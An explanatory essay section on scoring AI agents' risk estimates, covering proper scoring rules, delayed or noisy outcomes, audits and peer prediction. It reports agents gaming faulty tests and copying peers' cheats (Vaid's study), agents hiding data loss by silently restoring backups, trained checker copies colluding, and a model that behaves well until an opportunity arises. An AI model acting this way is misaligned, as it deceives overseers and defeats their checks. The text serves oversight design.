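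In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) reach a similar conclusion for forecasts of quantities such as inflation. They cite the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic theorem of statistics, by which the best test between two fully specified hypotheses compares how probable each makes the data. The ordinary log score already makes almost the same comparison. In their simulations, scores weighted towards extremes seldom detected the better forecast more often than unweighted scores did. When no observation reached the extreme region, the forecast that gave that region the lower probability got the better weighted score.

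### Judging only the disasters

An overseer with thousands of reports, most of them followed by no harm, may be tempted to check only the ones that preceded a disaster. Forecasters who expect to be checked only after a catastrophe do best to always predict one, a problem Lerch and colleagues call the forecaster's dilemma.

Lerch and colleagues ran a simulation comparing a forecaster who used all the available information with an "extremist" whose forecasts were always far too high. Over all cases, the extremist's mean squared error was 6.96, against 0.67 for the good forecaster. Among the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist did better, with an error of 1.61 against 2.12. The same reversal appeared in real forecasts of American growth and inflation, where the model that did best overall lost to a simpler one when they counted only the most extreme tenth or so of quarters.

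Forecasters can face penalties much worse than a poor score. After an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, a court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Italy's supreme court cleared the scientists in 2015. A scientist who expects to stand trial for a missed warning, but not for a false alarm, has a strong incentive to warn.

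Giving disasters extra weight causes a milder version of the problem with counting only disasters. Suppose an overseer multiplies the Brier or log penalty by 100 whenever data is destroyed, to make rare losses matter. An agent that believes the risk is 1 in 1,000 then minimizes its expected penalty by reporting about 9%. Lerch and colleagues cite a general proof that weights that depend on the outcome make a proper score improper. The overseer can safely group cases by the reported risk instead, for example by checking how many of the migrations that the agent rated below 1 in 1,000 went wrong.

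### What no score can see in the tail

Some harms vary in size, and an overseer may want the developer's probabilities for every possible amount of damage. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove that no proper score can reliably check the tail of such a forecast, where the damage is largest.

Brehmer and Strokorb's proof mixes two distributions. Suppose yearly damage follows an exponential distribution with an average of $1 million, so the true probability of damage above $100 million is below 10⁻⁴³. A forecaster instead reports a mixture that gives this distribution a weight of 999,999 in a million. The remaining millionth goes to a distribution with a much heavier tail, in which the chance of damage above x million dollars is 1/(1 + x). The mixture puts the chance of exceeding $100 million at about 1 in 100 million. This differs enormously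 from the true probability, yet the mixture's expected log score is at most about a millionth worse than the true distribution's. Shrinking the heavy-tailed share brings the expected scores arbitrarily close, but the mixture's tail still has the wrong shape at large enough damages. The proof applies to every proper score whose expected values are finite.

Under the same condition, the argument also covers the more worrying case, where the truth includes a small heavy-tailed share and the developer leaves it out. The expected loss then shrinks in proportion to that share. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, add that using several scores together doesn't help. Brehmer and Strokorb also prove that no scoring method can elicit the worst possible loss as a standalone number, because even a tiny chance of a worse loss changes the right answer completely.

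A yes-or-no event has no tail in this sense. Once both sides have fixed an event such as "damage above $100 million this year", a strictly proper rule separates any two probabilities by a definite amount, as it separated 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000 by 0.0014. Defined harms can therefore still be scored, but the theorem is a reason to ask about particular thresholds, or about a high quantile such as the damage that only one year in a hundred should exceed. Brehmer and Strokorb mention high quantiles as easier to elicit.

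### Can anyone show skill at rare events?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that a forecaster can justify a risk estimate to a sceptic in three ways: extrapolating from similar past events, deriving the figure from a trusted theory, or pointing to a good record of personal judgement. Human extinction caused by AI has no similar past events and no adequate theory. That leaves the forecaster's record, which they say can't show skill at rare events.

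Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event. F reports it exactly, while G never reports less than 1%. The probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the two forecasters differ on only about one event in a hundred. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that F would need around a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of outscoring G under the log score, and around a trillion under the Brier score. They conclude that nobody could detect a forecaster who systematically exaggerates rare risks.

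Those figures depend on F and G forecasting different events, so chance adds separate noise to each score. If both forecast the same events, most of that noise cancels, and the number of events needed falls to roughly 100,000 under either rule. The forecasters would disagree only on the thousand or so events with probabilities below 1%, so the rest would not help tell them apart. Larger exaggerations take fewer events to detect. If the real risk of a migration is one in a million, 300 migrations without harm are already 20-to-1 evidence against an estimate of 1%. It is therefore too strong to call exaggeration "undetectable" for actions that an agent repeats many times.

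Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion holds up much better for extinction. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median specialist forecaster put it at 0.38%. Survival is only 1.03 times as likely under the lower estimate as under the higher one, so observing it would barely help to show which was more accurate. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to receive a reward. People who forecast elections well may also not be good at forecasting extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor argue against governments restricting AI on the basis of such numbers, but accept that forecasts may help companies make private decisions. A regulator that licensed models according to a developer's yearly estimate would be using the numbers in the way they object to.

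### Scoring the near misses

When harm is very rare, the best approach is to score estimates of the more frequent events that lead up to it, rather than wait for the harm itself. Engineers identify such events with fault trees, which trace a harm back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Suppose a migration permanently destroys data only if three things go wrong: the script contains a destructive mistake (1 in 20), the test run misses it (1 in 10), and the backups fail to restore (1 in 5). Multiplying these gives 1 in 1,000. If the harm can also happen in other ways, the overseer calculates the probability of each and adds them up, subtracting any overlap.

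The overseer can now ask the agent for all three probabilities and score each one. The agent can only get their product down to 1 in 10,000 by understating at least one of them. If it spreads the understatement evenly, the evidence against it reaches 20 to 1 after about 220 migrations on average, instead of 2,100.

A cleverer agent would put the whole understatement into the last step and claim that backups fail 1 time in 50. Only one migration in 200 needs the backups, so exposing the understatement takes about 2,000 migrations, and the overseer has gained almost nothing. The overseer can fix this by testing that step separately, with regular drills in restoring from backup. About ten drills are enough on average.

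The drills help only if backups fail as often in a drill as they do after a real mistake, and they may not. One misunderstanding can cause all three failures. An agent that confuses the live database with the test copy, as Claude Opus 5 did in the case described earlier, can write a destructive script, run its test in the wrong place and overwrite the backups. Suppose all the destructive scripts and missed errors fall within the same tenth of migrations, and the backups always fail there too. The three failure rates could still be 1 in 20, 1 in 10 and 1 in 5, but the chance of losing data would be 1 in 20, fifty times the 1 in 1,000 that multiplying them gives.

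Multiplying the probabilities of the failures always gives the correct probability that they all happen, if each one is conditional on the earlier failures having happened. But the later conditional probabilities have the fewest observations. Assuming the failures are independent makes far more data usable, but the estimate may be wrong if they aren't.

Parulekar and Liu faced this trade-off when they estimated how often small language models produce a particular word fragment, with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. An existing method splits the model's internal activity into two parts and recombines them as if they were independent. This produces n² combinations from n samples but tends to overestimate the probabilities of the rarest events. Their own method approaches the rare event through a series of intermediate levels and multiplies the conditional probabilities,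 though it relies on a fitted model of the activity. It was usually more accurate when they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the older method could score better because it tended to overestimate.

Near misses can also be smaller versions of the harm itself. Narayanan and Kapoor accept extrapolating to large asteroid impacts from the thousands of small ones that astronomers have observed. Allen and colleagues offer a way to check such forecasts by testing separately whether outcomes exceed a high threshold as often as predicted, and whether the outcomes above it are as severe as predicted. They separate the tests because a forecast can pass one and fail the other. An overseer could apply both tests to forecasts of the number of records lost per incident.

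The extrapolation assumes that large harms arise in the same way as small ones, only less often. Physics supports this for asteroids. The assumption would fail for an AI model that behaved well until it had an opportunity worth taking, because there would be no earlier small incidents to extrapolate from. Scoring near misses also gives an operator a reason not to record them.

For the developer's yearly report, a fault tree might multiply the chance that the model attempts sabotage, the chance that monitoring misses the attempt, and the chance that a missed attempt kills more than a hundred people. Staff can measure the second by planting attempts and counting how many the monitors catch, but nobody has data for measuring the third. If reasonable people put it between 1 in 10 and 1 in 10,000, the final figure is uncertain by a factor of a thousand, however accurately the developer reports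 the other two.

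## What if the harm shows up years later, or is never clearly observed?

For every payment so far, we have assumed that the overseer soon learns whether data was lost. If the overseer learns this late, the payment's incentive is mainly weakened, and if the information is unreliable, the incentive is distorted. If nobody ever learns the outcome, the overseer must score the report against something else.

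### A payment ten years away

Suppose the overseer can score the estimate and pay the operator only ten years after the migration, and the operator discounts future money at 10% a year. A dollar in ten years is worth about 39 cents today (1/1.1¹⁰). The $2.25 advantage of honestly reporting 20% instead of 5% shrinks to 87 cents, while approval today keeps its full value. Many companies discount at about this rate. Gormsen and Huber (2025), in *Firms’ Discount Rates and Investment*, gathered figures that some 3,000 firms had mentioned on calls with analysts. The rates firms used to judge investments averaged three percentage points above their cost of capital, so a firm whose capital costs 7% would typically use 10%.

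If the payment date is fixed, discounting shrinks every payment by the same factor, so honest reporting is still the reporter's best strategy. The incentive is weaker, but the overseer could restore it by paying 2.6 times as much. It would have to pay even more if the reporter might not be around to collect. With a 5% chance each year that the operator closes down, a promised dollar is worth only 23 cents.

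A training reward may come too late to affect the agent, because it can't change a model that its developer retired nine years earlier. The developer can use the late outcome to train a successor, but the successor may work on different databases and make different mistakes. The employees who signed off on the risk report may also have left, and unless their contracts say otherwise, a bad score will have no consequences for them.

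### Harm can come early, but safety can't

Discounting changes the best report when the payment date depends on the outcome. If a report covers ten years and harm happens in year two, the overseer can score the report then, but it must wait the full ten years to confirm that no harm occurred. An impatient reporter therefore gives more weight to the payment for harm, which can come sooner. Extra penalties for disasters, discussed in the previous section, distort reports in the same way.

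Suppose a developer believes there is a 20% chance of harm within ten years, spread evenly over the period. At a 10% discount rate, payments after a harm keep 64% of their value on average, against 39% for payments after ten safe years. Harm counts 1.67 times as much, so under any strictly proper rule the developer's best report is

(0.2 × 1.67) / (0.2 × 1.67 + 0.8) ≈ 29%

Here an impatient developer overstates the risk. It would instead understate the risk if it could settle the question early as "no harm", for instance by retiring the model in year two.

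In *Time preference effects in forecasting*, Hoga and Lehmann (2026) looked for this bias on Metaculus, a forecasting site that awards reputation points as soon as a question resolves. They compared 775 questions that had a fixed resolution date with 798 that could resolve early, but only if the event happened. When forecasters said 25%, the event happened 23% of the time on the fixed-date questions and 17% of the time on the questions that could resolve early. The gap remained when they balanced the topics and compared each of 202 active forecasters with themselves. Events that happened 70% of the time received average forecasts of about 70% on fixed-date questions and 79% on questions that could resolve early. For events that happened 10% of the time, their fitted lines give 14% and 15%, so the data show little distortion at the low end, where most risk reports would fall.

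Impatience may not fully explain the gap. The forecasts looked 227 days ahead on average. For an event halfway through that period, forecasters would have to discount at about 65% a year for impatience alone to explain the gap at a true frequency of 30%. Hoga and Lehmann reply that the bias reverses when a question asks whether something will *not* happen, and they think a cognitive bias is unlikely to cause that. But people who overestimate the chance of change would show the same reversal.

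Whatever the cause on Metaculus, an overseer can remove this incentive by paying on a fixed date even if the harm happens earlier, which is the remedy Hoga and Lehmann prefer. Raising the payment each year to offset discounting would also work, but only if the overseer knew the reporter's discount rate. Neither remedy affects informal rewards, such as the credit a manager gets straight away when a warning comes true within a month.

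### Holding the money until the outcome is known

A deposit deals with the risk that the reporter can't or won't pay later. For example, the operator would hand over $100 when it makes its report and get back $100 × (1 − Brier score) ten years later.

Environmental regulators have long used deposits, which they call bonds. *A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management* (Costanza and Perrings, 1990) proposed that firms deposit the best current estimate of the largest damage they might cause. The money would earn interest, and the firm would get it back only by proving that the damage had not occurred and would not occur. The Hamilton Project (2023), an economic policy group, recommends bonds for gas drilling because producers understand the risks of their own projects better than regulators do, and no regulator can watch thousands of sites. Overseers of AI agents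 also tend to know less about the risks than the agents and their operators do, and they can't watch every agent.

A deposit that the operator simply forfeits after a harm discourages the harm but reveals little about its probability. The overseer learns only that the operator thought the activity was worth the risk of losing the deposit. To elicit an estimate, the overseer has to make the refund depend on the probability the operator reports. The deposit should be the same size whatever the operator reports, or the operator could put down less money by understating the risk.

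Deposits are also expensive. If the account earns 4% and the operator discounts at 10%, a $100 deposit returned with interest after ten years is worth $57 today, so the operator loses $43 even if nothing goes wrong. *Limits to Environmental Bonds* (Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy, 1991) lists firms' shortage of cash among the main limits of the method, along with moral hazard and legal restrictions. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, from AI Frontiers, describes a way around the shortage, in which investors put up the money and a legal entity separate from the AI developer holds it. The money is then still available if the developer goes bankrupt, but the investors lose their capital if harm occurs, so the developer has less to lose from a false report.

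In practice, governments have set deposits far too low. *Oil and Gas* (2019), by GAO, the office that audits American federal agencies, found that the government held an average of $2,122 in deposits per well on federal land. The minimum deposits dated from the 1950s and 1960s, and 84% of the deposits linked to wells were probably too small to pay for cleaning up their wells. Cleaning up a well costs about $71,000, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Modernized Oil and Gas Bonding Protects American Taxpayers*. In 2024 the government raised the minimum deposit covering all of an operator's wells in a state from $25,000 to $500,000. In June 2026 it proposed to go back to $25,000, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the government.

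Deposits work best when someone can estimate the cost of the damage. *Bonds, bankruptcy & waste cleanup* (Aghakazemjourabbaf and Insley, 2020) models a mine that keeps enough cash on deposit to pay for the whole cleanup if it closed that day. Slow damage is harder to cover. Resources for the Future's *Show Me the Money* cites an estimated cost of at least $1 billion for long-term acid drainage in Pennsylvania, mostly from abandoned mines and not covered by bonds. A deposit can't cover a harm that appears after the refund, and no developer could deposit enough to cover a catastrophe that killed millions of people.

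### When the alarm is unreliable

Now suppose the overseer never sees the data loss, only whether monitoring software raises an alarm. The software misses 20% of losses and raises a false alarm after 5% of harmless migrations. The agent believes the risk of loss is 1%. If the overseer treats every alarm as a loss, the agent does best by reporting the chance of an alarm, which is 0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.05, or 5.75%.

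Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, correct for this with a method that machine-learning researchers developed for training on mislabelled data. Let f be the false-alarm rate and m the miss rate. Let S₁ be the score a report would earn if the harm happened, and S₀ the score if it didn't. The overseer needs a payment A after an alarm and a payment N after silence that average out to the right score in both cases:

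- if the harm happened: (1 − m)A + mN = S₁
- if it didn't: fA + (1 − f)N = S₀

Solving the two equations gives

- A = [(1 − f)S₁ − mS₀] / (1 − f − m)
- N = [(1 − m)S₀ − fS₁] / (1 − f − m)

Each report now has the same expected payment as it would if the true outcome were observed, so a strictly proper rule stays strictly proper. The method fails only if f and m add up to 1, because an alarm is then equally likely whether or not a harm occurred.

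With the payment of $100 × (1 − Brier score), an honest report of 1% earns:

| | True outcome | Alarm only |
|---|---|---|
| Payment after a harm or an alarm | $1.99 | −$24.14 |
| Payment otherwise | $99.99 | $106.52 |
| Average payment | $99.01 | $99.01 |
| Standard deviation | $9.75 | $30.42 |

Scores based on alarms have the same average as scores based on true outcomes, but almost ten times the variance, because only one alarm in seven is real. The expected advantage of reporting 1% instead of 0.1% reaches twice the standard deviation due to luck after about 2,000 migrations with true outcomes, and after about 19,000 with alarms. In Liu and Chen's formula, the variance grows with the inverse square of 1 − f − m, but that factor less than doubles the variance here. The rest of the increase comes from false alarms outnumbering real losses. If the risk were 1 in 1,000, the variance would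 be 86 times as high as with true outcomes.

The correction also depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If the overseer assumes 5% and the real rate is 6%, the chance of an alarm is 6.74%, and the agent's best report is (0.0674 − 0.05) / 0.75, or 2.3%. If the real rate is 4%, its best report is zero. Mistakes about the miss rate matter much less. If the software really misses 30% of losses, the best report falls only from 1% to 0.87%. To keep the error in a 1% report to about 0.1 percentage points, the overseer would need to measure the false-alarm rate on about 80,000 migrations known to be harmless. It can measure the miss rate by deliberately corrupting test databases, though real losses may be harder to spot than planted ones.

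### Scoring before the outcome is known

An overseer that can't wait ten years could score a report against someone else's forecast today. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, replace the outcome in the Brier score with a proxy, which is an estimate of the event's probability. If the report is r and the proxy is t, the penalty is (r − t)², and its expected value is

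(r − average of t)² + variance of t

The reporter can't change the second term, so their best report is the average value they expect the proxy to take. The rule is therefore strictly proper exactly when the proxy is unbiased, meaning that it equals the true probability on average, whatever that probability is. Individual proxy values can still be far off. The outcome itself, counted as 0 or 1, is an unbiased but very noisy proxy.

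Witkowski and colleagues tested the idea on 98 questions from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament for American intelligence agencies. Their proxy was the average forecast m, moved away from 50% by the formula m² / (m² + (1 − m)²). This corrects for forecasters staying too close to 50% because each has only part of the evidence. For 210 pairs of forecasters, they checked how well scores on one set of questions predicted which forecaster would do better on another set of 30. By their estimate, proxy scores on 30 questions identified the better forecaster 73% of the time, compared with 82% for scores based on outcomes. With four or fewer questions, proxy scores did slightly better than outcome-based scores because they varied less.

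The experiment tested the proxy as a way to rank forecasters. Nobody was paid by the proxy score, so the forecasters had no reason to game it, and the experiment can't show whether it would keep reporters honest. The formula would also be dangerous for rare harms, since it turns an average forecast of 1 in 100 into about 1 in 10,000.

Private information causes a deeper problem. Suppose an operator discovers a defect that raises the risk from 1% to 5%, but outside experts don't know about it and keep estimating 1%. The operator then scores best by reporting 1%, because the proxy, the experts' estimate, is biased given what the operator knows. The rule therefore fails just when the operator has something important to disclose. A later forecast by investigators who have seen everything the operator had seen would avoid this, if it were unbiased.

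When nobody ever learns the outcome, the overseer can't directly check that condition or the error rates in a surrogate score. The overseer has to use evidence from similar cases with known outcomes, or compare reporters with one another.

### Audits and investigations

Sometimes the outcome can be observed, but checking for it is expensive. The overseer could examine one migration in twenty, chosen at random after the report, multiply its score by twenty, and pay nothing on the rest. The expected payment stays the same, so honest reporting still maximizes it, although the payments vary more.

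Investigating only known incidents would leave out the losses that nobody noticed. Suppose 100 of 10,000 migrations destroy data and the monitoring software behaves as before. It raises 575 alarms, 80 of them real, and misses 20 losses among the 9,425 migrations that raise no alarm. An overseer who investigates every alarm and a random 5% of the other migrations makes about 1,050 checks and should find 81 losses, 80 from the alarms and one from the sample. Because the sample covers one in twenty of those migrations, its one loss counts as twenty, which brings the estimated total to 100. The overseer no longer has to assume any error rates, but the sample could easily contain no losses or three instead of one.

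Random checks aren't enough if unaudited reporters are rewarded for whatever they claim. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat, 2026) studies this problem using students who grade their own home exams. In the equivalent problem for risk, the reporter's reward is one minus the risk they report, and the overseer can audit only some reports.

Meir and colleagues first assume that an audit reveals the true figure, as when an operator says that 10% of its internal tests failed and the auditor can count the failures. Everyone receives at least a minimum reward, say 0.6, and the overseer audits lower figures more often. If an operator claims 10%, the overseer audits it 33% of the time when a liar can only lose the reward, 16% when the overseer can also impose a fine of 1, and 6% when the fine is 4. In each case, a liar averages exactly 0.6 after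 fines, which is no more than honest reporters are guaranteed. The drawback is that reporters with high failure rates receive more than they should. They prove that no scheme can reduce both this overpayment and the number of audits without sometimes punishing honest reporters.

An audit of one migration reveals only whether it destroyed data, and an honest agent that reported 1% will sometimes be unlucky. For such cases, one of their schemes audits a report of r with probability 1 − r. It pays 1.25 − r if there is no audit and 1.25 if an audit finds no harm, and it charges 0.75 if an audit finds harm. If the agent believes the risk is p, its expected payment is

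1.25 − 2p + p² − (r − p)²

The last term is the Brier score's loss from misreporting, so the honest report is again best. But the overseer has to audit 99% of the agents that report a 1% risk. Halving the number of audits would raise the largest penalty from 0.75 to 3.75.

### Hiding the harm

A reporter who loses money when the overseer finds a harm can gain by hiding it. Under the Brier payment, an operator that reported a 1% risk of data loss gets $98 more if a loss stays secret. If it expects to hide nine losses in ten, the report that maximizes its expected payment falls from 1% to 0.1%. Because the overseer doesn't see the hidden losses, the operator appears to be calibrated and to have an excellent record.

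Some remedies for other problems make hiding harm more attractive. With the surrogate payment above, suppressing an alarm is worth $131, whether or not the alarm is real. The rules that put extra weight near zero are even worse. Under the one that kept its incentive constant as the risk fell, an operator that reported a risk of 1 in 1,000 would gain 1,000 points by hiding a harm.

An operator can hide a harm without lying by keeping fewer logs, and an agent can do it by restoring a damaged table from backup without mentioning it. Training that penalises an agent only for the harms its developer notices could reinforce the habit of hiding them. But missing evidence doesn't prove concealment. The missing logs from Anthropic's contractor platforms, for example, seem to have been an oversight.

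One response is to punish concealment separately. If audits uncover one in twenty hidden losses, an operator that reported a 1% risk will disclose a loss only if the extra fine for hiding it exceeds about $1,860. That is nineteen times the $98 the operator pays for disclosing. The overseer could collect the fine in advance as part of a deposit. It could also store the logs itself so that the operator can't edit them.

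Under Costanza and Perrings' rule, the firm must prove that no damage occurred. Missing evidence counts against the firm, so it gains nothing by destroying evidence. But the rule also gives the firm a reason to report the probability that it will fail to prove there was no damage, rather than the probability of damage. An operator that believes the risk of data loss is 1%, but expects to lack proof after one in ten harmless migrations, would do best to report about 11%.

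## Can reports be scored against one another when there is no outcome?

Suppose the overseer never learns whether a migration destroyed data, because it has no reliable alarm and can't wait for an investigation. It can still ask several agents about the same script and use what economists call peer prediction, which pays each reporter according to how its report relates to the others' reports. For example, suppose one migration in a hundred is harmful, and two agents, the checkers, each read the script and either flag it as harmful or call it safe. Each checker flags 90% of the harmful migrations and mistakenly flags 1% of the harmless ones, and their mistakes are independent.

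### Why paying for agreement fails

The simplest scheme, which *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) calls output agreement, gives a checker one point whenever its answer matches its colleague's. Two honest checkers match on 82% of harmful migrations (0.9² + 0.1²) and on 98.02% of harmless ones (0.99² + 0.01²), so each earns on average

0.01 × 0.82 + 0.99 × 0.9802 = 0.9786

A checker that skips the script and always says "safe" matches an honest colleague whenever the colleague raises no flag. That happens 98.11% of the time, so the checker scores 0.9811.

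Even a checker that has read the script and found a problem does better to report "safe", because that is more likely to match its colleague's report. False alarms are about as common as real ones, so a migration that looks harmful to one checker is harmful only 48% of the time, and the colleague will flag it only 43% of the time. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, describe the same problem in online reviews. A buyer who has a bad experience with a seller with an excellent record still expects the next buyer to be satisfied, so a reward for agreeing with the next buyer discourages the complaint.

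### Scoring the prediction behind a report

They treat each checker's report as a forecast of the other checker's report. The overseer calculates this forecast, so the checker doesn't have to. If one checker flags, there is a 43.4% chance that the other also flags, compared with 1.1% if the first answers "safe". The overseer then scores the forecast with a strictly proper scoring rule, using the other checker's actual report as the outcome.

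If the payment is $100 × (1 − Brier score) and the colleague reports honestly, a checker that has found a problem earns $17.88 more on average by flagging it than by saying "safe". A checker that has found nothing loses the same amount on average by flagging a problem anyway. Honesty is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning no reporter can gain by changing its behaviour if the others don't change theirs.

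The scheme also rewards reading the script, but only slightly. A checker that always says "safe" without reading it gives up $17.88 on each of the 1.9% of migrations it would have flagged, which averages 34 cents across all migrations. If only 1 in 1,000 migrations were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, that average would fall to about half a cent. Miller and colleagues show that the overseer can multiply all payments by the same factor until reading the script is worth the effort.

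The method depends mainly on two assumptions. First, the checkers and the overseer must share prior beliefs, here the 1% harm rate and the two error rates, and the overseer must know them. Second, the checkers' impressions must be independent given whether the migration is harmful. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating the prior from past ratings. That is easy for film ratings, but for harms the overseer needs past cases where it learned the outcome, the same data it would need for the surrogate scores in the previous section.

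The same method can elicit a numerical risk estimate. An agent that reports a risk of r implies that an honest colleague will flag with probability 0.01 + 0.89r. If the overseer scores that implied forecast with the Brier score, an agent that believes p but reports r loses 0.79(p − r)² on average by misreporting, about four-fifths of what it would lose if the overseer could see the outcome. The incentive to be honest is therefore nearly as strong as with a visible outcome when harms are common, but it remains weak when they are rare.

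A reporter who knows something that the others can't know is a harder case. Suppose a checker recognises a subtle fault that its colleague will certainly overlook. The checker is sure that the migration is harmful and that its colleague will treat it like any harmless one, so flagging it costs the checker about $18. Miller and colleagues compare such reporters to yes-men, employees who say what they expect the boss to think. They recommend asking about enough separate aspects that nothing else a reporter knows helps it predict the next report. An overseer can do that for a restaurant by asking about food, decor and service, but it can't list in advance the faults that it doesn't know about.

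### The Bayesian Truth Serum

Drazen Prelec's *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004) removed the need for the overseer to know the prior. Each respondent in a large group gives an answer and also predicts what share of the group will give each answer. The payment has two terms:

- information score: ln(actual share giving your answer ÷ the group's average prediction of that share)
- prediction score: for each possible answer, the actual share × ln(your predicted share ÷ the actual share), added up

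The first term rewards answers that are surprisingly common, and the average in it is a geometric mean. The second term is the log score for the respondent's prediction, shifted so that a perfect prediction scores zero.

To see why that favours honesty, imagine a large group of the same checkers reading one script. If the migration is harmful, 90% of them flag it. The checkers that flag it predict that 43.4% of the group will do so, and the rest predict 1.1%, so the group's average prediction is about 30%. A flag is three times as common as predicted. The information scores work out as follows:

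| | A flag earns | "Safe" earns |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful migration | +1.10 | −1.79 |
| Harmless migration | −0.12 | +0.006 |

A checker that has found a problem puts the chance of harm at 48%, so it expects to score 0.46 by flagging and −0.85 by saying "safe". It therefore flags even though it expects most of the group not to, the case in which scoring by plain agreement failed.

The respondents must still share a prior, even if the overseer doesn't know it, and each one's impression must be an independent draw from the same pool of opinion. The group must also be large, but the overseer can't calculate how large because that depends on the prior (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026, *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*). When the two terms have equal weight, all payments add up to zero, so the group as a whole can't profit from any scheme, though one member can profit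 at another's expense. The Truth Serum treats respondents as equally well informed. *Collective Revelation* presents a mechanism that adjusts for differences in expertise, again without any observed outcome.

### Subtracting chance agreement

When checkers review many migrations, the overseer can score them without asking for predictions. A checker gains a point if their answer matches a colleague's on the same migration, and loses a point if their answer on a second migration matches the colleague's answer on a third. Answers about unrelated migrations match only by chance, so the subtraction removes the credit checkers would get for agreeing just because both say "safe" most of the time.

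Honest checkers agree by chance on 0.0189² + 0.9811² = 96.29% of pairs of unrelated migrations. Their average payment is their agreement rate on the same migration minus this chance rate, 0.9786 − 0.9629, or about 0.0157. A checker that always reports "safe" matches an honest colleague 98.11% of the time whether they check the same migration or unrelated ones, so its average payment is zero.

*Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) credits this design to Dasgupta and Ghosh, who assumed yes-or-no answers and a positive correlation between any two reporters' impressions. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues extended it to any number of possible answers in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016). Their Correlated Agreement mechanism counts two different answers as a match if they occur together more often than they would by chance. According to *The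 Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021), the mechanism needs as few as two reporters and two tasks, and the overseer only has to know which pairs of answers are positively correlated. *The Square Root Agreement Rule for Incentivizing Truthful Feedback on Online Platforms* (2015) notes that honest reporting then earns strictly more than any equilibrium in which answers are unrelated to what the reporters saw.

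That guarantee is weaker than it sounds for risk. Suppose two checkers each answer "negligible", "low" or "high", and when one answers "low" or "high", the other is more likely to give either of those answers. Correlated Agreement then treats "low" and "high" as the same answer. A checker that always reports "low" instead of "high" scores just as well, and when it reports "low", the overseer learns only that the risk isn't negligible.

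The payment for honesty is also small and shrinks in proportion to the harm rate. At a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, two honest checkers earn 0.0016 per migration.

### Equilibria nobody wants

Under each of these guarantees, a checker does best by reporting honestly if the other checker is honest. Other strategies can also be the best response when the other checker uses them, and some pay more than honesty does. The table gives each checker's average payment when both use the same strategy.

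| What both checkers do | Plain agreement | Miller and colleagues' payment | Agreement minus chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report honestly, with independent errors | 0.9786 | $98.48 | 0.0157 |
| Always say "safe" | 1 | $99.99 | 0 |
| Always say the opposite of what they found | 0.9786 | $67.64 | 0.0157 |
| Report honestly, but make identical errors | 1 | $99.38 | 0.0371 |
| Flag scripts whose names begin with A to M (half of them) | 1 | $83.96 | 0.5 |

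Two checkers that always say "safe" predict each other perfectly, so they earn more than two honest ones under the payment rule of Miller and colleagues, who recognise the danger of collusion. With three or more reporters, the overseer can make each one fund another's payment, so that they can't all gain together. The overseer can also wait until the reports are in before choosing who will be scored against whom, and send suspicious patterns to an outside expert.

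Subtracting chance agreement means that checkers who always answer "safe" earn nothing. It doesn't distinguish honest checkers from ones that consistently invert their answers, though an overseer would probably notice checkers that flagged 98% of all migrations. More troubling, the last row shows that checkers that sort scripts by an irrelevant feature earn about thirty times as much as honest ones, because they agree perfectly and their answers vary a great deal. The theorems rule this out by assuming that two checkers have nothing in common except what they learn about the harm. That assumption fails when two agents read the same file, because they share everything in it.

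Training makes such patterns easier to reach. In a Nash equilibrium, neither checker can gain by changing its behaviour alone, but if a developer trains a single model to play both checkers, every update changes both. The model can then drift towards whichever pattern scores highest, without any plan to collude.

Errors can coincide for the same reason. Two copies of one model were trained on the same data and tend to miss the same faults. In the extreme case, shown in the fourth row, the copies add nothing to each other's information but earn more than twice as much as independent checkers. An overseer that hires and keeps the highest-scoring checkers would fill its team with copies.

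### How bad behaviour spreads without a plan

Agents can also fall into a bad pattern by seeing one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that only code written to game it could pass. The instructions forbade such code. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed or report the faulty test.

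Working alone, 7% of agents running on an OpenAI model cheated. Vaid then let agents read a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Among those that saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Marking the cheat as rejected reduced cheating but did not stop it. When an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that saw the results still cheated.

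In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings, cheating on the first problem was 12% after three rounds instead of 30%. On a second problem, none of the networked agents cheated. Models also differed, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat.

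These agents weren't estimating risk, but they had a strong tendency to imitate one another even without a reward for it, and peer scoring would add one. That is a good reason to keep every report hidden until all of them are in, as Miller and colleagues' basic scheme does. It is also a reason to keep the scores hidden, since an agent that sees a high score for an understated risk can copy the cheat.

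### Forecasting the forecasters

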